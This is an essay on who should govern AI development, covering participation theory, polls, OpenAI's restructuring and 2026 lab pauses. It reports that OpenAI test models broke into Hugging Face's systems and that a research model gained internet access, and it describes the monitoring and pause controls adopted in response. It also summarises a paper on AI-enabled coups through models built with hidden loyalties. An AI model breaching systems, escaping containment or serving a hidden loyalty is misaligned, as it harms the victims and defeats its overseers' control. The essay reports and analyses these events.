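# Who should shape AI: a few developers, or artists, craftspeople and the public as well?

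## What it means to shape AI, and the arguments about who should

A few companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs' staff decide what the systems are for, what material they learn from, how they respond to users and when they reach the market. Those choices affect many people who had no part in them. *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, points out that the large technology companies did not invite unions or advocates for teachers, artists or writers to help design systems such as ChatGPT, although these groups had a great deal at stake.

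Some people think that practitioners, meaning people who know a field by working in it, should share in decisions about AI, along with members of the public who have no special expertise. Others think a powerful technology is safer when the people who understand it control it. The two sides often argue about different things, because "shaping AI" can refer to several decisions and "having a say" can mean different degrees of power.

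### Seven decisions in the making of a model

Most current AI systems are built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The developer first decides what the product should do, for which customers, and how much money and computing power to spend on it. Staff then collect training material, which for a chatbot means a vast quantity of web pages, books and computer code. They filter out duplicates, spam and whatever else they judge unfit.

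In the main stage of training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that it uses to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. At each step the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is almost zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand, so what it can do depends heavily on the choice of text.

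At this point the model can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. To address this, developers put it through a second stage of training. People write sample answers, raters (human or automated) pick the better of two replies, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Some developers also use a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. Testers then look for errors, bias and dangerous abilities before the company decides whether to release the model.

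| Decision | When it falls | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Before training | Which tasks the system should do, and for whom |
| Training data | Before and during the main training | Whose work goes in, in which languages, and with what permission or payment |
| Rules of behaviour | Second stage of training | What the model refuses, and whose values the raters apply |
| Testing | Before release, and again afterwards | Which harms to look for, who looks, and what result would stop a release |
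| Release | After testing | Who gets access, and whether outsiders may have the weights |
| Use | After release | Where a school, employer or police force puts the system to work |
| Pace | Throughout | How soon to start on a stronger model, and how long to leave for testing |

How much influence people have over AI depends partly on when they are consulted. According to Data & Society, user input rarely enters AI development until it is too late to make real changes to the model or its data. Decisions about use are easier to reverse than decisions about training data. A hospital can stop using a tool after a year, but the sure way to remove an illustrator's pictures from a trained model is to retrain it without them. A lab can therefore give outsiders a say over use with little disruption to its business, while a say over purpose, data or pace would affect the core of that business.

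### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often speak of "democratising" AI, but the word does not always refer to these decisions. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that the labs use it in four senses.

Democratising use means letting many people use a tool. Stability AI promised that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, would let billions of people make art. Democratising development means letting more people help to build AI. Over a thousand volunteer developers made the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages, in about a year. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government helped fund it. Democratising profits means sharing the money more widely. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a firm would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits in any year when those profits exceeded a very high threshold,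 for example 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, as Meta did to some extent when it put difficult policy questions to groups chosen to represent the wider population.

In *Mapping the Responsible Democratization of Generative AI through Participatory Futuring*, Jansen, Sankaran and colleagues based a 2026 workshop on the scheme. They changed only one heading, widening "profits" to "benefits" to also include what people gain from access.

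These aims can conflict. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from open access to an AI tool for discovering drugs, and a malicious user could use the same tool to find new poisons. A public with real influence might well choose to license a few laboratories to use the tool and share out the medicines. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, and consider wider use, development or profit-sharing desirable only so far as the people affected would want it.

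Their argument is also relevant to open weights, which are model files that a developer publishes so that others can run and modify the model. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publication by warning against a "centralised, unelected entity" in control of the technology. He did not address who should make such an important decision. Publication is also hard to reverse. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a week later they had leaked online.

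The weakness of putting governance first is that someone has to provide the democratic process. Seger and colleagues concede that existing institutions reach only to the borders of democratic countries, and that volunteers have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else. They see more promise in groups chosen by lottery, which could in principle represent even the world's population.

### How much power a say carries

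The usual scale for degrees of participation comes from American city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor districts, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on citizen participation. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to engineer support or to correct residents' attitudes. On the third, informing, information usually flows only from officials to residents. Consultation invites opinions through surveys and hearings, and placation seats a few residents on a board where others can outvote them. Residents gain power only from the sixth rung up, starting with partnership, in which they and officials negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone. Delegated power gives residents the dominant voice over a plan, and citizen control puts them in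 charge of the whole programme.

For AI, four levels are enough. People are *informed* when a developer tells them what it is going to do. They are *consulted* when they can respond but someone else decides. This level covers both consultation and placation, and gives people advisory power. They are *sharing the decision* when they can negotiate it or block it, and *in control* when they hold the majority or run the project themselves. These last two levels give them decision power. Manipulation and therapy fall below all four. The closest modern practice is participation washing, in which an organisation consults people for appearance or free labour but gives them no influence.

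Residents with only advisory power can still change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents agreed to drop the course and create credit institutions instead, but nothing obliged the planners to listen. Residents in Philadelphia threatened to campaign against the city's application for federal money. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organisation and its staff, and the right to hold back any plan until the two sides had settled their differences. Arnstein counted only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities that reached any significant sharing of power, and all but one of those did so only after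 residents made angry demands.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, because neither residents nor officials form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also thought the objections to community control deserved to be taken seriously, including higher cost, lower efficiency and conflict with professional standards. A group high on the ladder has more power but can still make bad decisions.

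Applying this idea to AI instead of city districts raises a further problem, because a neighbourhood has boundaries, whereas a foundation model may affect people almost anywhere. Tennison and Davies, who run Connected by Data, a British campaign for community influence over data and AI, respond to this in *Let's give people power over AI*. They want unions, school governors and patient associations to deliberate about the systems introduced in their own workplaces, schools and clinics. This suits decisions about how AI is used, but it does little to give people influence over training data or the pace of development, which a lab settles once for everybody.

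### Five claims behind the argument

The arguments for and against wider participation rest on five claims: practitioners know things developers do not, people affected by AI are entitled to a say, concentrated control is dangerous, expert-led development is safer, and participation can be made to work. The claim about entitlement is a value judgement. The other four are mainly factual, although calling something "dangerous" or "safer" also involves judging which harms count.

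Denver is a small example of practitioners and residents knowing things that planners did not. Much of what an illustrator or typesetter knows is also tacit, meaning they learned it by doing and cannot fully put it into words, so developers cannot simply look it up. Advocates sometimes take this to justify more than it does. A company could hire practitioners, learn from them and still make every decision itself. Their knowledge is a reason to consult them, but giving them a vote is justified only if that knowledge gets lost whenever somebody else decides, or if they have a right to the vote anyway.

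Tennison and Davies argue that the people affected by a technology, not its vendors, should have the moral authority to make ethical decisions about its development and deployment. Members of a public advisory panel, writing in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), put it more modestly, saying that they are not technology experts but are experts in their own lives. No experiment could refute this, but one can dispute what follows from it. Patients have a stake in which medicines reach the market, yet most countries leave licensing to a regulator that answers to an elected government, and few patients demand a seat on the committee. Someone could fully accept that affected people are entitled to this authority and still think that ordinary law satisfies the entitlement.

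Concentration means that a few organisations control AI's direction through their money, computing power, data and staff. Senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington forum that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI, as reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Seger and colleagues argue that one actor in sole control can do great harm through one bad decision, and that fierce competition makes bad decisions more likely. They draw a comparison with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which followed cost-cutting by BP. The comparison is a good argument for outside checks, but it does not show that they have to come from the public, since a competent inspector might have worked as well.

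The argument for expert-led development starts from misuse. If a model can help design a poison, each additional person with access to the weights is another possible source of harm, and judging how dangerous the model is takes technical skill. This argument may be right, but it doesn't necessarily favour the companies, because government evaluators and independent scientists are experts too and have no product to sell. It is also consistent with the claim about concentration, since a few skilled people might avoid accidents and still steer the technology to suit themselves.

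Davies and Tennison (2025) argue in *The Participatory Turn* that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for public input at speed and scale, answering the complaint that participation is too slow, complex and expensive. They add that members of the public make nuanced and informed decisions when invited to. Both organise such exercises for a living, so their claims need independent support. Participation should also be judged by whether it changes a decision without making it worse, not just by whether people turn up and deliberate sensibly.

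### Whom the public would have decide

Polls cannot settle who is entitled to shape AI, but they give some idea of how much say people want. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports a survey of 2,050 UK adults from 19 to 21 November 2025. Asked to choose between two views, 52% leaned towards requiring a public consultation before AI enters the public sector, and 20% towards the view that experts are better equipped to decide. The question covered only one of the seven decisions, use, and only in public services. The majority leaned towards consultation, which gives the public only advisory power.

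In the United States the question has more often been about governments and companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults interviewed on 18 and 19 June 2026. Asked for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies", 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 16% said the companies should, and 35% were not sure. These answers total 100%, so respondents had no way to choose a citizens' panel or a union. The survey also found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, which suggests that distrust of the companies does not extend to experts in general.

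People's views on who should shape AI depend on the decision. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 US adults, in which 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. The poll also asked about surveillance and autonomous weapons, where a company's refusal may look like a safeguard. A person could consistently want a lab to be free to refuse a use and also want the government to be able to block a release.

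*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes the poll that comes closest to the question of public control, a September survey of 1,502 registered US voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide AI's future, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. An advocacy organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll, and offering a choice between the public and billionaires tends to steer respondents towards the public. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues, which leaves some doubt about how many of them would give their time to take part.

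## OpenAI's change of ownership and the case against concentration

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity. By November 2026 investors valued it at about $1.25 trillion. Between those dates, its board, staff, investors and critics fought over who should control it, and two American states negotiated terms for its new structure. The dispute left an unusually full public record of what outsiders can get from a frontier AI lab.

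### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and a group of technology investors and companies committed $1 billion. It planned to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Outsiders could see and use the work but had no part in choosing it, which places the public at the first of four levels (informed, consulted, sharing the decision, in control).

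OpenAI soon needed more money. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and it created a for-profit arm to raise them (OpenAI, 2019). Returns were capped at 100 times the sum invested for first-round investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, benefits all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only those without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

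These rules restrained investors, but they gave no seat to users, workers or public bodies. The public's protection depended on a small board's judgement and its ability to enforce that judgement.

### The board dismisses Altman and has to give way

The directors tested their power on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave the board and his post as chief executive. They said they had lost confidence in his leadership after a review found that he had lacked candour with them. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of employees then signed an open letter seeking Altman's return. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, also openly backed Altman.

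Even the two people who replaced Altman as chief executive did not support the board. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Mira Murati, who ran the company for the first two days, pushed for Altman's reinstatement. Her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. Altman was back within a week. A reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

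The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run a laboratory without its staff and its main investor. A supporter of expert control could argue that the people who knew the company best corrected a poor decision. A critic could answer that the charity's one real check failed the first time anybody used it. The public was only informed of these events and had no part in them.

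### What outside groups changed in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation, a profit-making company that must also pursue a stated public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. The campaign Not For Private Gain, which included a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this would have left the nonprofit with the powers of an ordinary minority shareholder.

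The campaigners knew charity law and OpenAI's earlier promises in detail. They had no vote, so they wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

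It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign achieved. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the two attorneys general prompted the change. Delaware had opened its review in October 2024, six months before the campaign's first open letter. The campaigners probably supplied arguments and public pressure to officials who were already interested. If so, they were at the level of being consulted, though they had more effect than most people at that level.

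Other critics thought the revised plan still gave away too much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try in November 2023, which partly contradicts Weissman, but its defeat supports his wider point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the charity with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

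Musk sued to have Altman removed and the restructuring reversed. In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late and the judge dismissed the suit, as CityNews' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

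### The Nonprofit Commission

In April 2025 OpenAI also convened its own commission of five people, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to gather views on how its philanthropy could address long-term social problems. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations in three months and gave the board ten recommendations in July.

The participants knew things about AI's effects that a lab's staff might miss. One spoke of "algorithmic eviction" by invisible systems, and a rural group asked whether people could get a share of the money earned from their data. Many complained that consultation usually comes after the decisions.

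Most of the report concerns grants, education and community organising, but a few passages address the technology itself. The commission wanted any social media or creative product from OpenAI to favour accurate information, disclose how it promotes content and protect users' creative autonomy. It proposed paying outside groups to test AI systems for dangerous weaknesses. It also praised an arrangement with the American Federation of Teachers, a union that wanted educators to have a say in building the tools they use. None of this would have given outsiders the right to decide what went into the training data, how a model behaved or when OpenAI released it.

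The recommendations were not binding, as Newsday noted. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but did not commit itself to any of the ten. The commission did get two things it asked for, continued nonprofit control and continued supervision by the attorneys general. But OpenAI had announced that nonprofit control would continue two months before the report appeared, and the attorneys general negotiated the continued supervision. The commission's members and the people they heard were consulted, mainly about charity. The Decoder had objected at the outset that critics were asking who controlled the most advanced systems, and that more charitable work would not answer them.

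### The terms set by the attorneys general

Delaware and California agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring, in return for about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how they work. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Selling the company or changing its mission requires the foundation's written approval. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

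The foundation's safety committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change of control, and the state may hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine them. The attorney general can use that time to go to court but has no automatic veto.

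Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, which brings it close to the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder. This was the only time in OpenAI's history that anyone outside the company and its backers shared a decision, and those outsiders were elected law officers with the power to sue.

| Step | What people outside the company obtained | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
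| Founding, 2015 | A promise of published research and shared patents | Informed |
| Profit-making arm, 2019 | An account of the new structure | Informed |
| Altman's dismissal and return, 2023 | Announcements, while staff and Microsoft forced the outcome | Informed |
| Campaign against the restructuring, 2024–25 | A hearing from officials who then won changes | Consulted |
| Nonprofit Commission, 2025 | Non-binding advice, mostly on philanthropy | Consulted |
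| Attorneys general's terms, 2025 | Enforceable commitments and notice of major changes | Sharing the decision, through state officials |

Not For Private Gain judged the result much better than the original plan, but says the public lost the cap on investors' profits and an earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed. The rule that puts the mission first covers only safety and security, not matters such as lobbying. Decisions about what AI is for and what data it is trained on presumably fall outside the rule too, unless a particular choice raises a safety problem.

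### Who can overrule management now

When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Later funding has changed these percentages. By October 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion and held about 13%, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). The foundation's control comes from the special shares, so it does not depend on the percentage it owns.

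On paper, the foundation's board can overrule management by replacing directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Other shareholders have less power to remove directors. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation, with its 26%, had opposed a removal, they would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to win.

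At the closing, seven of the eight directors of the foundation, which oversees the company, also sat on the company's board, including Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The agreement required one more director to leave the company's board within a year. Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, which may help, but it is still a lot to expect people to supervise their own decisions on behalf of humanity. The safety committee's exact powers also depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI had not published when the campaigners wrote.

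At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, while its grants that year came to about $41 million, roughly a four-thousandth of that sum, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its giving has since grown quickly, with $1 billion in grants approved over eight months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). These grants spread some of the profits, but they give the charities that receive them no influence over OpenAI's next model.

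### How concentration could do harm

Critics of concentration make several separate arguments, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

The cost of entry keeps most organisations out. OpenAI's founders thought in 2015 that $1 billion would last for years. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion in a single round, and Stargate, a data-centre project it announced with partners in 2025, has a planned budget of $500 billion over four years. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent roughly $21 billion in three months, or about $230 million a day, excluding the shares it gave to staff.

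No university or artists' association can match that. Even OpenAI depends on larger firms. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reported that OpenAI told investors Microsoft supplied a substantial part of its financing and computing power. Part of the money pays for serving existing users, so the figures overstate the barrier to newcomers. A newcomer could build a useful model for far less, though probably not one that led the field.

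Whoever provides such sums will want a return, and this affects what gets built. In 2019 OpenAI said it would concentrate on new technology and leave commercial products aside. By late 2026 it had about 100 million paying users and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The foundation also has an interest in financial returns, since it receives extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Commercial pressure makes a company attentive to its customers, and many people find ChatGPT useful, but it does much less for illustrators whose pictures were used to train a model and who never bought a subscription.

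When one company's model is used this widely, its mistakes also affect more people. OpenAI's paying users made up 8.5% of those who used ChatGPT each week, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users. A fault that harmed one in 100,000 of them would harm nearly 12,000 people. OpenAI's list of legal risks in March 2026 included several lawsuits over suicides that ChatGPT allegedly triggered. A central developer can also correct a fault for everyone at once. The concern is therefore strongest for errors the developer does not recognise, such as a poor grasp of a minority language, because nobody else can repair the model.

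Large companies may also influence the people who regulate them. The California memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's growing presence in the state, and its first commitment keeps the headquarters there. In June 2026 OpenAI was discussing selling a stake to the US government, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A government that owned part of a lab would profit from the company it was supposed to restrain. None of this proves that officials went easy on OpenAI, and the two attorneys general won real concessions. But they were bargaining with a company their states badly wanted to keep, and a smaller state might have settled for less.

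The most serious of these arguments concerns political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a country has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would make that cooperation unnecessary. The paper describes three routes to a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that governments or armies later adopt. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks.

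This argument is about future systems. It assumes that AI will replace most of the human help a coup requires and that one group will have a lead its opponents cannot close in time. OpenAI's history shows why the first assumption matters. In 2023 its employees got their chief executive reinstated because the company could not operate without them. Another workforce might use the same leverage to stop a chief executive, but employees lose that leverage as AI takes over more of their work.

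### What competition changes

The industry's leaders accept at least part of this critique. When OpenAI filed for a share sale in June 2026, Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed and that a handful of companies or governments should not control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). One reply to the critics is that the market is already distributing AI. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, and with Google and Musk's xAI. Several Chinese developers and Mistral in France publish models with open weights. Amazon keeps its main models closed, but in December 2026 it released Ergo, an open-weight model, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

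The reply weakens some of the arguments. Customers who distrust one lab can move to another, and a hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so a mistake by one firm need not reach everyone. Rivals with systems of similar strength also make a seizure of power harder, because no group has exclusive access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend sharing advanced capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. Open weights help less if the strongest models stay closed. They also carry a risk of misuse, and nobody can recall them once they are released.

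AI developers also have financial ties to one another. Amazon was among the leading investors in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, as was Nvidia, whose chips much of the industry uses. Microsoft names OpenAI as a competitor but owned more than a quarter of it when the restructuring closed.

Competition among developers does not give anyone else a say in how AI is built. A subscriber can choose between five chatbots, but an illustrator cannot withdraw pictures from the training data by switching between them, since all five developers may have collected the same pictures. When a landlord uses AI to screen tenants, the landlord is the customer, so the tenants don't even get to choose the product. Open weights give outsiders more say, because they can adapt a model and decide how to use it, but only after the developer has chosen its original purpose and training data. A publicly funded model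 would add a developer that voters could in principle instruct, rather than another company.

Competition can even make it harder to share power. A lab that let artists veto training data, or let a citizens' panel delay a release, would put itself at a disadvantage to rivals that did not. Labs can slow down by choice, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, but a rule that binds every developer avoids the problem more reliably. OpenAI foresaw the danger in its charter, where it promised that if a responsible project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The attorneys general required the new company to adopt the charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

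## Pauses and withheld findings: the case for leaving decisions to experts

Despite their rivalry, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026 and withheld some discoveries that attackers could have used. Their staff made these decisions quickly and mostly in private, which supporters of expert control consider the right way to handle a dangerous technology.

### OpenAI stops training for eleven days

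In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the start-up that had coordinated the work on BLOOM. OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks to harden its training environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

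Under the company's new rules, as Fortune (2026) described them, monitoring software should alert the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

OpenAI began a second, wider pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central control that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff must now also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

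OpenAI made this decision itself, and the public was only informed. A group of residents could probably have added little on the first day, when engineers had to find out how a model had reached the internet. By the eleventh day, the question was how much evidence of safety should be enough to start again. The answer depends partly on how much risk people outside the company are willing to bear, but OpenAI decided without consulting them.

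### Anthropic delays its next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for a slower pace in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work to prevent risks needed time to catch up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long main stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

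The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no incident prompted it. He called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

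In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also halted the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research more capable ones. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from building capabilities to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

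Outsiders contributed evidence and pressure. Some weeks before the announcement, Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data and interview its staff. They estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that lab employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Neither group had a vote on the delay, and neither did Anthropic's new shareholders, who had been able to buy its stock since 19 November. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

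### Two sets of cryptography findings

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, if anyone builds one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different problems. In late 2026, unreleased AI models produced two separate sets of findings about encryption, which press reports and rumours often confused.

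One set concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the new standards rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Over the last weekend of November, more than 20 specialists formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess the work. They found that the main attack fell far short of breaking the current standards, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. They recommended combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot defeat both. They also asked the labs to disclose their failed attacks, including which systems had resisted and how much effort the labs had spent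 on each.

The other set remains secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

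The National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency responsible for codes, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which the work would continue only in small teams that coordinate with the agency. On 5 December, the companies announced no pause and argued against slowing legitimate research. If these reports are right, even the NSA could only advise the labs on what to investigate.

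| Event | Who decided | What part outsiders had | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | The public was informed | Eleven days from halt to restart |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | METR supplied evidence some weeks earlier | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Lattice papers | Anthropic | Cryptographers and the US government were consulted | Two weeks from sharing to publication |
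| Withheld weaknesses | OpenAI and Anthropic | The US government was consulted | Dates of discovery kept private |

### What a small expert group does well

Few people had the skill to judge these findings. On 26 November the journal Nature asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, while making clear that this was a rumour. By the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used method that the lattice papers did not break, and a vote taken then would mostly have reflected how frightened people were. Even a correct proof would not have settled the matter for most readers because, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When*, a computer can verify a theorem without showing that it has the security consequences people attribute to it. Somebody still has to work out how much computing an attack would need and which real systems it would threaten.

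Experts inside a lab can also act fast. A rule that gives staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm leaves no time for a hearing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that AI models, meanwhile, went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in four years.

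Secrecy is perhaps the best reason for keeping the group small. Suppose a lab wants to ask a thousand people whether it should publish a way to break a common form of encryption. If it describes the method to them, a single leak would make the method public whatever they decide. If it does not, they must judge a danger they cannot examine. The lab could also correct a mistaken decision to withhold the method by publishing it later, but it could never undo publication. Twelve people sworn to secrecy could examine the method without leaking it, and some of them could be outsiders, so the argument rules out only open consultation on the details.

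Secrecy also had drawbacks. Elliot Glazer, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, called it shameful that Anthropic and others had withheld the lattice result for weeks, because the silence had caused needless panic. Mowshowitz disagrees, since the labs did turn out to have more serious discoveries. Both could be right, because early reassurance about the harmless papers would have calmed people but might also have persuaded them that there was nothing else to worry about.

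### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give another argument for keeping dangerous knowledge in few hands. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the scientists think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Soon the details are widely known.

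Each scientist estimates in good faith whether publication would do more good than harm, but each estimate contains some error. If any member of a group can act alone, the group does whatever its most optimistic member prefers. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone in it is far too optimistic.

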